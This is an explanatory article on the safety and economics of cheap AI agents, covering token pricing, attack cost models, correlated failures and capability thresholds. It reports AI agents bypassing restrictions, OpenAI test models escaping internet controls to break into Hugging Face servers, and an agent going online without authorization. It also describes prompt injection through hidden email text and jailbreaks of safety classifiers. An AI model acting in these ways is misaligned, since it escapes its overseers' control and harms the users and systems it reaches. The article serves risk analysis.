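# Safety Issues of Cheap, Widely Deployed AI Agents

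## What inexpensive AI agents are and how they are sold

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent can cancel a subscription by opening the site, finding the account page and cancelling there, whereas a chatbot would explain the steps to the user. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, similarly describes agents as writing and running code or using websites and apps "instead of only answering questions".

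Until recently, only the most expensive models could do this well. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) described a mid-priced model that could make plans and use browsers and terminals at a level that had required larger, more expensive models a few months earlier. Small models have since improved too. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports Anthropic's scores for Haiku 5.5, the small model it released in October 2026. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a desktop computer, Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4%, against 15.7% for Haiku 4.5, which was a year older. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% and Haiku 4.5 scored zero. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but favorable test settings are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

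"Cheap" is a relative term. A cheap model either sells for well below the price of its developer's most capable model or runs on modest hardware that the user owns, and what such models can do changes over time. Cheap agents raise many of the same safety questions as expensive ones, but more people can afford to run them, and each person can run more copies at once.

### How the loop works

The model only reads and writes text, and a program around it does everything else. The program first sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form of input it accepts. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as an address to fetch or a command to run. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text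 and sends the whole text back. The model reads it all again and chooses its next step. This continues until the model writes an answer without a tool call or reaches the developer's limit on steps or spending.

Since the program executes the calls, it can also hold them back. A developer can make it ask for the user's permission before a payment or a deletion. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company charges $0.08 an hour for hosting an agent, but not for the time the agent spends waiting for somebody to confirm a tool call.

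A weakness of this design is that the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page reach the model as parts of one text. Labels mark the source of each part, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently, so it has to learn to do so in training.

### What one task costs

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and set separate prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). For example, a user might ask an agent to read the return policies of three online shops and summarize them in 300 words. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Suppose the request, the instructions and the list of tools total 1,000 tokens, each tool call takes 100, and the summary takes 400.

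| Call | What the model does | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the first page | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | Reads it, asks for the second | 3,600 | 100 |
| 3 | Reads it, asks for the third | 6,200 | 100 |
| 4 | Reads it, writes the summary | 8,800 | 400 |
| Total | | 19,600 | 700 |

The three pages hold only 7,500 tokens, but the bill covers 19,600 tokens of input because the model has no memory between calls and rereads the whole history each time. Model developers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which means they store text the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's middle model, a cached token has cost a twentieth of the normal input price since October 2026.

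Without caching, the task costs about 0.23 cents on Haiku 5.5, where a million tokens cost $0.10 to read and $0.50 to write. It costs 4.6 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 18.5 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most expensive model on general sale. A thousand runs would cost $2.31 on Haiku and $185 on Fable.

Most real work uses more tokens than this. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request before the agent opens a page, and a long page of technical documentation adds 25,000. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding on Claude Opus 5, a large model from earlier in 2026, uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, including hosting. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens as a typical single call by a coding agent. That call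 costs 18 cents on Google's two flagship models at their December prices, and would cost less than half a cent on Haiku 5.5.

Prices per token can be misleading, though, because models differ in how much they write. Many reason at length before they act, and developers bill that reasoning as output. *Gemini API Pricing*, an article on the business site Under30CEO, repeats figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that give an example from October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote around 62,000 tokens per test task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000. At its full price, Argon cost more per task ($3.98 against $3.26), although Astra cost two and a half times as much per token.

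### Why developers sell tiers

A large model needs more computation per token than a small one, and much paid work, such as sorting support tickets, doesn't need a large model. So developers sell a range of models and tell customers which tier suits which job. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most production use and Opus for the most complex reasoning.

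Competition is also pushing prices down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, an agency report from September 2026, describes both companies as under pressure to earn a return on huge investments while low-cost rivals, especially Chinese ones, undercut them. The smallest models have had the largest price cuts. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by about 80% and its middle one by 20% in July 2026, and left the price of its largest unchanged.

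Developers have several ways to make a small model, and they often combine them. The simplest is to train a model with fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that each token takes less arithmetic. In distillation, a developer trains the small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which usually gives a better result than training it on the original data alone. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. That shrinks a model of 10 billion parameters from about 20 gigabytes to 5, small enough for an ordinary laptop, at some loss of quality. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom explain which methods they used. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Haiku 5.5, which is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove it.

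### Prices in late 2026

The table below gives standard prices in US dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's prices come from its own price list, CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* and Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Prices for OpenAI's larger models come from its *Flagship models*, and those for its two smaller models, Terra and Luna, come from an OpenAI help page. The company's November list is consistent with the help page, since it shows both smaller models at half those rates for slower processing. Google Cloud lists prices for the middle Gemini models, and Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Carbon vs Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives an approximate price for Flash.

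| Developer | Tier | Model | Input | Output | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Small | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | October | CNA |
| Anthropic | Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Upper | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | December | Faisal |
| Anthropic | Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | November | Mint |
| OpenAI | Small | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | November | OpenAI |
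| OpenAI | Lower middle | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | November | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Middle | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | November | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Top | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | November | OpenAI |
| Google | Small | Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $0.75 | about $3.75 | November | Financial Express |
| Google | Middle | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | December | Faisal |
| Google | Upper | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | December | Faisal |
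| Google | Top | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 | $20 | December | Faisal |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the top model costs 80 times as much per token as the small one. Google's price range is much narrower, although it also sells an older and lighter model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for bulk work. The Haiku price applies to prompts under 100,000 tokens and is five times higher for longer ones. About 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were under that threshold, according to The Free Press Journal.

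Price is only a rough guide to ability. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's general index when it launched in October at an introductory price of $2 and $10. Even its full price is half that of the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Among small models, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same prices, but in Anthropic's tests Luna scored 48.9% on OSWorld and 16.4% on Terminal-Bench, well behind Haiku on both.

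The figures also go out of date within weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported on 9 November that Anthropic had priced its new top models 20% below GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month, OpenAI had priced its next Astra the same as Anthropic's models. Google, by contrast, doubled the price of Argon and Carbon on 1 December, when their introductory rates ended. Anthropic's small tier became more expensive for years before it became cheap. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, traced its input price from $0.25 for the first Haiku to $0.80 and then to $1. Even so, the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen steeply over the long run.

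Open-weight models have no single price. Anyone can download one, so any hosting company can sell access at a price it sets, and a person who runs one on their own computer pays only for the machine and the electricity. That person needs no account, and the developer has no record of what the model does.

### One model directing many

Price differences between tiers have encouraged setups in which a large model plans a job and hands the pieces to small ones, known as subagents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends using Haiku 5.5 as a subagent to Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 on coding work. Google is previewing a command called /swarm, which lets a user give one instruction and have several agents plan, build and check different parts of a project, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*.

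Suppose a company wants to search 200 long pages of documentation for outdated advice. Opus 5.5 reads a brief of 5,000 tokens and writes a 100-token instruction for each of 200 copies of Haiku 5.5. Each copy reads one page (26,000 tokens with its instructions) and returns 400 tokens of findings. Opus then reads its own plan and all the findings, and writes a report of 2,000 tokens. The Haiku copies cost $0.56 in total and Opus costs $0.88, so the job costs $1.44. If copies of Opus did the reading, that part alone would cost $22.40 instead of $0.56. The small agents work at the same time, so reading all 200 pages takes about as long as reading one.

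Much larger teams already exist, though the examples that companies advertise do not yet use small models. Anthropic says, according to Mint, that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours and with very little human help. A team of similar size helped build a working operating system in eight days.

Two features of this arrangement matter for safety. The person who gave the instruction sees a report at the end, but would have to look up the 200 separate records behind it. And the cheapest model in the system reads the outside material, where an attacker could have planted something.

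Revenue gives only a rough idea of the size of the business, because it combines subscriptions with sales by the token and covers chat as well as agents. Gulf News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Many people also use capable agents without paying by the token, or without paying at all. For example, Sonnet 5 became the default model for Anthropic's free users on the day it was released in June.

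### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage because its user wants it to, because an outsider has taken control of it, or because it does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic tests its models for all three.

The most familiar case is a user who means harm, such as someone who asks an agent to write malware, collect people's personal data without permission or run hundreds of fake accounts. The developer can train the model to refuse, screen requests with a classifier (a separate model that looks for harmful ones) or close the user's account. These measures do little once the user has downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it. This is also the only case in which the wrongdoer pays for the tokens, so a lower price lets them do more with the same budget.

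An outsider can hijack an agent without an account with its developer by planting instructions in something the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Checks on the user don't prevent this attack because the user is an honest victim, who also pays for the tokens the agent spends working against him. Attackers have more opportunities as more agents read email and web pages, regardless of who runs them.

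In the remaining case, there is no attacker. An agent doing an ordinary task may delete files it should have kept or bypass a restriction that was in its way. The best-known examples from 2026 involve test systems. The Straits Times reports that in July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, an agent at OpenAI went online without authorization, and the company partly suspended the training of its most advanced systems. Cheap models can't do everything those systems can, but Anthropic points out in its assessment of Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer never intended. Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour as low for Haiku, the same as for the larger Sonnet 5.5. That rating doesn't cover how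 often a small model does ordinary damage over millions of routine tasks.

The categories can overlap. A criminal whose own agent refuses a task might plant instructions that make other people's agents carry it out, which is both misuse and hijacking. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent that leaked a file was following a planted instruction or had misunderstood its user.

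## Why price and volume matter: arguments and cost models

A criminal who attacks people for money has to pay for every attempt, including the ones that fail. Whether an attack is worth running depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), the money that a success brings in (V) and the cost of making the attempt (c):

expected profit per attempt = pV − c

Cheaper agents lower c. If p and V stay the same, some attacks that used to lose money begin to pay.

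In a hypothetical fraud, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each success brings in $500, so the expected gain is 5 cents per attempt. Each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, and the table compares two token prices.

| | At $5 per million tokens | At $0.25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.50 | $0.025 |
| Expected gain | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Expected profit | −$0.45 | $0.025 |
| Expected profit on a million attempts | −$450,000 | $25,000 |
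| Success rate needed to break even | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

At the lower price, the criminal can afford to fail 9,999 times for each success, even though the fraud is no more convincing. A price cut like this matters only for attacks with an expected gain between 2.5 and 50 cents, and nobody has a good count of those. Other attacks were already profitable at $5 or still lose money at $0.25.

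This example simplifies by using flat prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding tasks on the model Kimi K3. About 90% of the tokens were cheap cached input, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but about half of the cost. The average price was roughly $1 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $3 for input and $15 for output.

Real tasks can also use many more tokens than the invented one. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents answered questions about an archive of scanned financial records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 2.8 million tokens and 62 cents per attempt, or 22 cents per million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.56 per attempt and Gemini 4 Argon cost $2.45. So $0.25 per million is already a realistic average price for agent work on a mid-priced model, but 100,000 tokens is a short job. If a fraud attempt took as much work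 as one of these questions and each victim lost $500, about 1 in 800 attempts would have to succeed to cover the cost of using Sol.

### Why human time used to limit fraud

Before agents, the main cost of tailoring an attack to one person was labor. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have poor security habits. They answered that an attacker targeting a million people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the information is worth.

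Agents have made that kind of research much cheaper. The earlier task of reading and summarizing three web pages costs 0.23 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5. Running a search of similar length on each of a million people would cost about $2,300, if the model complied. Most of the results would still be useless, because few accounts can be accessed with just a dog's name.

Herley's 2012 paper *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* applied the same reasoning to scam emails. Sending an email costs next to nothing, but each reply leads to a long conversation that a person has to conduct. A scammer therefore loses money on people who reply and then become suspicious. An absurd opening email discourages those people from replying, so the scammer spends time only on the most trusting.

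The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. A victim who pays loses $2,000, and a conversation costs $30 of a person's time. The agent's cost is based on an estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that the most capable models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That estimate is a loose guide to the cost of a scam, because it applies to tasks long enough that the model succeeds only half the time, and those are mostly software tasks.

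| Opening email | Who answers the replies | Replies | Victims who pay | Income | Cost of conversations | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A person | 1,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Absurd | A person | 100 | 8 | $16,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Plausible | An agent | 1,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $900 | $19,100 |

A scammer who uses an agent no longer has a reason to filter out cautious people, who used to be a waste of time. A plausible email becomes the better choice, and it reaches those people too.

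Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, 2025) extended the argument to breaking into computers. They observed that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using one standard attack on millions of people. They modeled an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building an exploit for it. That cost does not depend on the number of victims.

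Attackers concentrate on popular software partly because a program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Suppose an attacker could make $1 from each user of the smaller program. The attacker would lose $10,000 if finding a flaw took $20,000 worth of a human expert's time, but would make $9,500 if an agent found one for $500.

Labor also limits what attackers do once they are inside a system. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, works the same way on every machine. A criminal might earn more by searching each victim's messages for blackmail material, but no gang can afford to pay people to read a million inboxes. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models could do that reading. In May 2025, they considered some of their attacks still too expensive for wide use but expected falling prices to change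 that.

### How fast prices are falling

Developers often keep an existing model's price the same and then release a better model at a similar price, so researchers tend to track the lowest price of any model that reaches a given test score.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores Epoch tracked, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last. In an earlier example from Epoch's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 per million tokens and clearly beat GPT-3's score on a broad test of academic knowledge.

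In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower but still rapid fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, of 5-fold to 10-fold per year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition between hosts should keep profit margins thin, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left about a 3-fold improvement each year from algorithms. Chips have improved more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

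The same researchers found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold per year, because those models were getting larger and reasoning for longer. An attacker who needs the newest abilities may therefore pay more each year, while one who needs only last year's pays much less.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same job. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of them correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Each token cost more on the newer model, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, a rate of a little over 5-fold per year.

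*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a University of Oxford study, gives a lower estimate. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of ability built from 4,605 test scores, and estimated that the price per token for models of equal ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own list price would have shown a fall of only 7% a year, because nearly all of the decline came from new models. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the price at equal ability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

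The disagreement makes a large difference to the hypothetical fraud. At $5 per million tokens, each attempt costs 50 cents. The fraud breaks even at 5 cents per attempt, so token prices would have to fall tenfold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time until the fraud breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks at a given level | 13-fold | 11 months |
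| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given test score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal ability | 40% | 4½ years |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while an attacker can pick the cheapest model that works. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price for models above a fixed level of ability fell by only 37% or 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. The result also depends on the tests used to build the ability scale. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimated fall in the overall index shrank to around 30% a year.

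In August, Zhu also published a result on the price per completed task, but withdrew it in the November revision because the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate from September, so they can't be used to test that estimate.

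The faster estimates are probably more accurate for a patient attacker, because they track the cheapest way to get a job done. Zhu's data also end before October 2026, when Haiku 5.5 launched at a tenth of its predecessor's input price. But prices fall in jumps, so a yearly rate is a poor guide to any particular year.

### Running a campaign on a few old chips

An attacker can avoid list prices by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND position paper, estimates how much hardware that would take.

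Puri began with model size, using a public Hugging Face leaderboard of more than 5,000 open models and averaging each model's scores on six tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. That score was modest even then, since the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. Puri warns that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, which would make the small ones look more useful than they are.

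The paper then estimates the computing needed to reproduce each of four kinds of harm from recent history with models of under 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Historical case | What the models have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored fraud emails | Theft of over $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Political botnet | 13,000 accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
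| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported in 2023 | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |
| Fake nude images | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

Puri measured how much work each kind of output takes on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, using Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 for text. Puri then ran many simulations that varied the length of the campaign, the amount of material and the size of the model, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks the simulations left out, such as looking up the victims.

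A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimates for all four, and Puri found that ten would cost thousands of dollars second-hand on eBay.

The tenfold allowance matters because agents read far more than they write. In the email campaign, it allows at most about 110,000 tokens of research on each of Ubiquiti's roughly 1,000 employees. That would be enough for a quick search, but it is much less than the millions of tokens agents used on each question in *TreasuryQA Bench*.

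Puri also compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI, to see whether governments could block the campaigns by restricting access to computing power. According to the paper, all five needed more computing than any of the campaigns. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 100,000 trillion and a million trillion operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements took ten times as many.

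That claim looks too strong for the smaller workloads. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens with a model of 7 billion parameters takes around 68,000 trillion operations. The paper's figure for transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call center is only 10 to 100 trillion. The comparison holds for the protein research and the advertising system. A limit low enough to stop the botnet would stop them too, which is why Puri doubts that lowering the computing thresholds in current laws would help.

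The biggest uncertainty is whether models of this size can carry out the campaigns. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven they can, but expects that they soon will be able to if they can't already. In one experiment that the paper cites, models as small as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models, but writing a persuasive message is only one step in a campaign. The simulation gives a good estimate of c, the cost of an attempt, but very little information about p, the chance that it works.

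### The costs that remain

For many attacks, the text was never the main expense. The botnet's 65,000 posts would cost about $3.40 to generate on Haiku 5.5, assuming a 150-token prompt for each and that the model would write them. The operator would also need 13,000 accounts. At an invented figure of 10 cents each to open and maintain, the accounts would cost $1,300.

Criminals also have to turn a successful fraud into money they can spend. In 2012, Florêncio and Herley argued that online bank fraud had plenty of stolen passwords but too few money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their accounts and pass them on. Agents might help recruit mules, but they don't remove the need for them.

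Suppose the criminal in the invented fraud has to give up half the takings to get the money out. The expected gain drops from 5 cents to 2.5 cents, which is what the tokens cost at the lower price. If accounts and email addresses add another cent per attempt, the fraud loses money. Free tokens would make it profitable again, but only by 1.5 cents per attempt. As tokens get cheaper, whether an attack is profitable depends more on the other costs.

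The success rate can also change, because failed attempts attract attention. A bank that sees a thousand clumsy attempts can block the next ten thousand, and an email provider can close the accounts that sent them. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, since an error in 10% of attempts reduces the takings by only 10%. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, similarly point out that attacks can be profitable at very low success rates when each attempt is cheap. This is right as long as a failure costs only the tokens and doesn't make later attempts less likely to succeed.

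Competition has a similar effect. If the fraud is profitable, other criminals will copy it, and people who have seen the same scam repeatedly are harder to fool. In theory, newcomers keep arriving until the expected profit is close to zero. Even then, the public faces more attempts and probably more losses than before.

There is some reason for caution in predicting that cheaper tools will cause a surge in crime. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2019) found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Both criminals and banks had better technology by the end of that period. But this was before capable language models, so we can't infer from it how well banks would do against agents.

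Defenders can buy cheap agents too. Having Haiku 5.5 read a 500-token email costs about 0.005 cents, while each fraud attempt costs the criminal 2.5 cents. But a filter also has to read all the legitimate mail. If one email in a thousand is an attack, screening costs 5 cents per attack, twice what the criminal spends. A filter that stopped 90% of the attacks would still make this fraud unprofitable, because it would cut the criminal's expected gain per attempt from 5 cents to 0.5 cents. Another tenfold fall in token prices would make it profitable again.

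In software security, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to run attack agents on their own systems and fix the weaknesses the agents find. A large company has good reason to pay for this, but a volunteer who maintains a program with 10,000 users may not have $500 for a search. Even after a weakness is fixed, users still have to install the update. So cheap agents are likely to help well-funded defenders most, and may do the least for small targets that used to be too much trouble to attack.

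### Failures in large numbers

Cheap agents can also cause more accidents, simply because people use them more:

expected failures = number of sessions × failure rate

If an agent deletes something it should have kept in one of every 100,000 sessions, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day can expect this about once every 100 days. A service that runs 10 million sessions a day with an equally reliable agent can expect it 100 times a day. The chance of at least one failure in N sessions is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the failure rate. At this failure rate, the chance reaches 63% after 100,000 sessions, which is more sessions than most developers could run in a test for such a rare mistake.

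A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing capacity for agents at 4.6-fold in a year. If use grew at the same pace, the failure rate would have to fall by 78% a year to keep the number of failures constant. Capacity is only a rough guide to use, since companies may leave some of it idle or use it for longer tasks.

Switching to a cheaper model can increase both the number of tasks a company runs and the share of them that fail. For example, a company might replace its top model with a small one at an eightieth of the price and run 50 times as many tasks. If the small model fails five times as often per task, the company gets 250 times as many failures while paying less than before. Most of these failures may be trivial, so the harm also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

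The total number of failures doesn't show how they are spread over time. Suppose 10,000 companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The average is 100 failures a day. If the failures are independent, almost every day has between 70 and 130, and support teams can plan for them. If all the agents run the same model and fail for the same reason, 99 days out of 100 have no failures and the remaining day has 10,000. The average is the same, but 10,000 failures in one day could overwhelm the people who repair the damage.

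Real systems fall in between. If the failures of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(Nf(1 − f)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)), where N is now the number of agents. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 10 failures if ρ is 0 and about 100 if ρ is 0.01.

Agents that run the same model can fail together. Because they share parameters, an unusual input that confuses one copy is likely to confuse others, and a developer's update can change all of them at once. An attacker can also test planted instructions on their own copy until one works, then use it against other people's agents. Popular models therefore attract attackers for the same reason popular software does.

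Shared flaws also weaken a standard protection, which is to have a second agent check the first. If each agent independently misses 1% of errors, both miss only one error in 10,000. If they run the same model and miss exactly the same errors, both miss one in 100, and the second check adds nothing. Using a different model for the check helps, unless both models learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

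Sharing a model makes repairs easier when the developer hosts it, because one fix reaches every customer at once. People who have downloaded an open-weight model have to install a new version themselves, and many may never hear that they need one.

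## How companies and laws decide which models get which protections

Developers protect some of their models more than others. Before a release, they test what a model can do in a few dangerous areas, mainly biological and chemical weapons and hacking. If the model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer adds stronger protections. A cheap model that stays below the threshold is sold with fewer protections.

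These thresholds are about disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A fraud that took $500 from each victim would need 400 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. OpenAI deliberately set the bar this high, though it also has safeguards against many smaller harms.

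### Ruling out the need for more protection

In 2025, Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. Models clearly below that threshold got ASL-2 protections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two levels of protection. At ASL-2, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, bans dangerous uses in its terms and gives users ways to report problems. ASL-3 adds classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with a weapon. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that gets past the classifiers on a wide range of questions. It also hires firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks, and guards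 the model's parameters more closely against theft. Weaker models get fewer protections because Anthropic believes they would add little to the risk of a catastrophe even if an attacker had full access to them.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 at a lower protection level than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already had ASL-3 protections. Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, three times as much as Haiku, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts entry-level Claude Haiku 4.5 hybrid reasoning model* (2025).

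Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 explains that the company gave the model only "rule-out" tests because it belonged to a smaller model class. These tests check whether a model is far enough below a threshold to do without the stronger protections. Anthropic tested several versions, including helpful-only versions, which lack the usual training against harm and so show what the model can do. It reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests and compared them with those of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with ASL-2 protections.

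| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The software problems tested whether the model could work by itself on tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and the threshold was 50%. The hacking challenges had no threshold because Anthropic's policy did not set one for hacking at any level.

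Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds in every area. That was generous for the first virology task, where Haiku scored 0.76 and the *Risk Report* gives the threshold as 0.8. Haiku also scored slightly higher than earlier models on the hardest part of a test of evading the screening that companies apply to DNA orders, though it did not pass that part reliably. Anthropic gave these results less weight because Haiku did badly on the second virology task, which suggested it could not design genetic sequences dependably. This is reasonable because a real project would need every step to work, but it depends on a judgment about mixed results.

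These tests had no human participants, unlike the uplift trial Anthropic had run on Sonnet 4, which measured how much a model helps people compared with the internet alone. Participants in that trial had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also used Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, about 1.7 times as much, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Both ratios were below the threshold of 2.8.

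Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 did not need ASL-3 protections because it scored about the same on automated tests as Sonnet 4, which had not helped people enough to need them. This reasoning assumes that models with similar test scores give people similar amounts of help, which nobody checked for Haiku. Anthropic also skipped the government testing it had arranged for earlier models, on the grounds that Haiku was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

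Opus 4 had stayed under the threshold in the trial as well, and every participant who used it made errors that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic still gave the model ASL-3 protections because the company no longer felt it could rule out the need for them. A developer using this method can protect a model without first proving that it is dangerous, and should choose the stronger protections when a result is close.

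### How protections moved down the price scale

After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model with similar or greater general ability. That threshold stayed the same while cheaper models improved, so they began to reach it.

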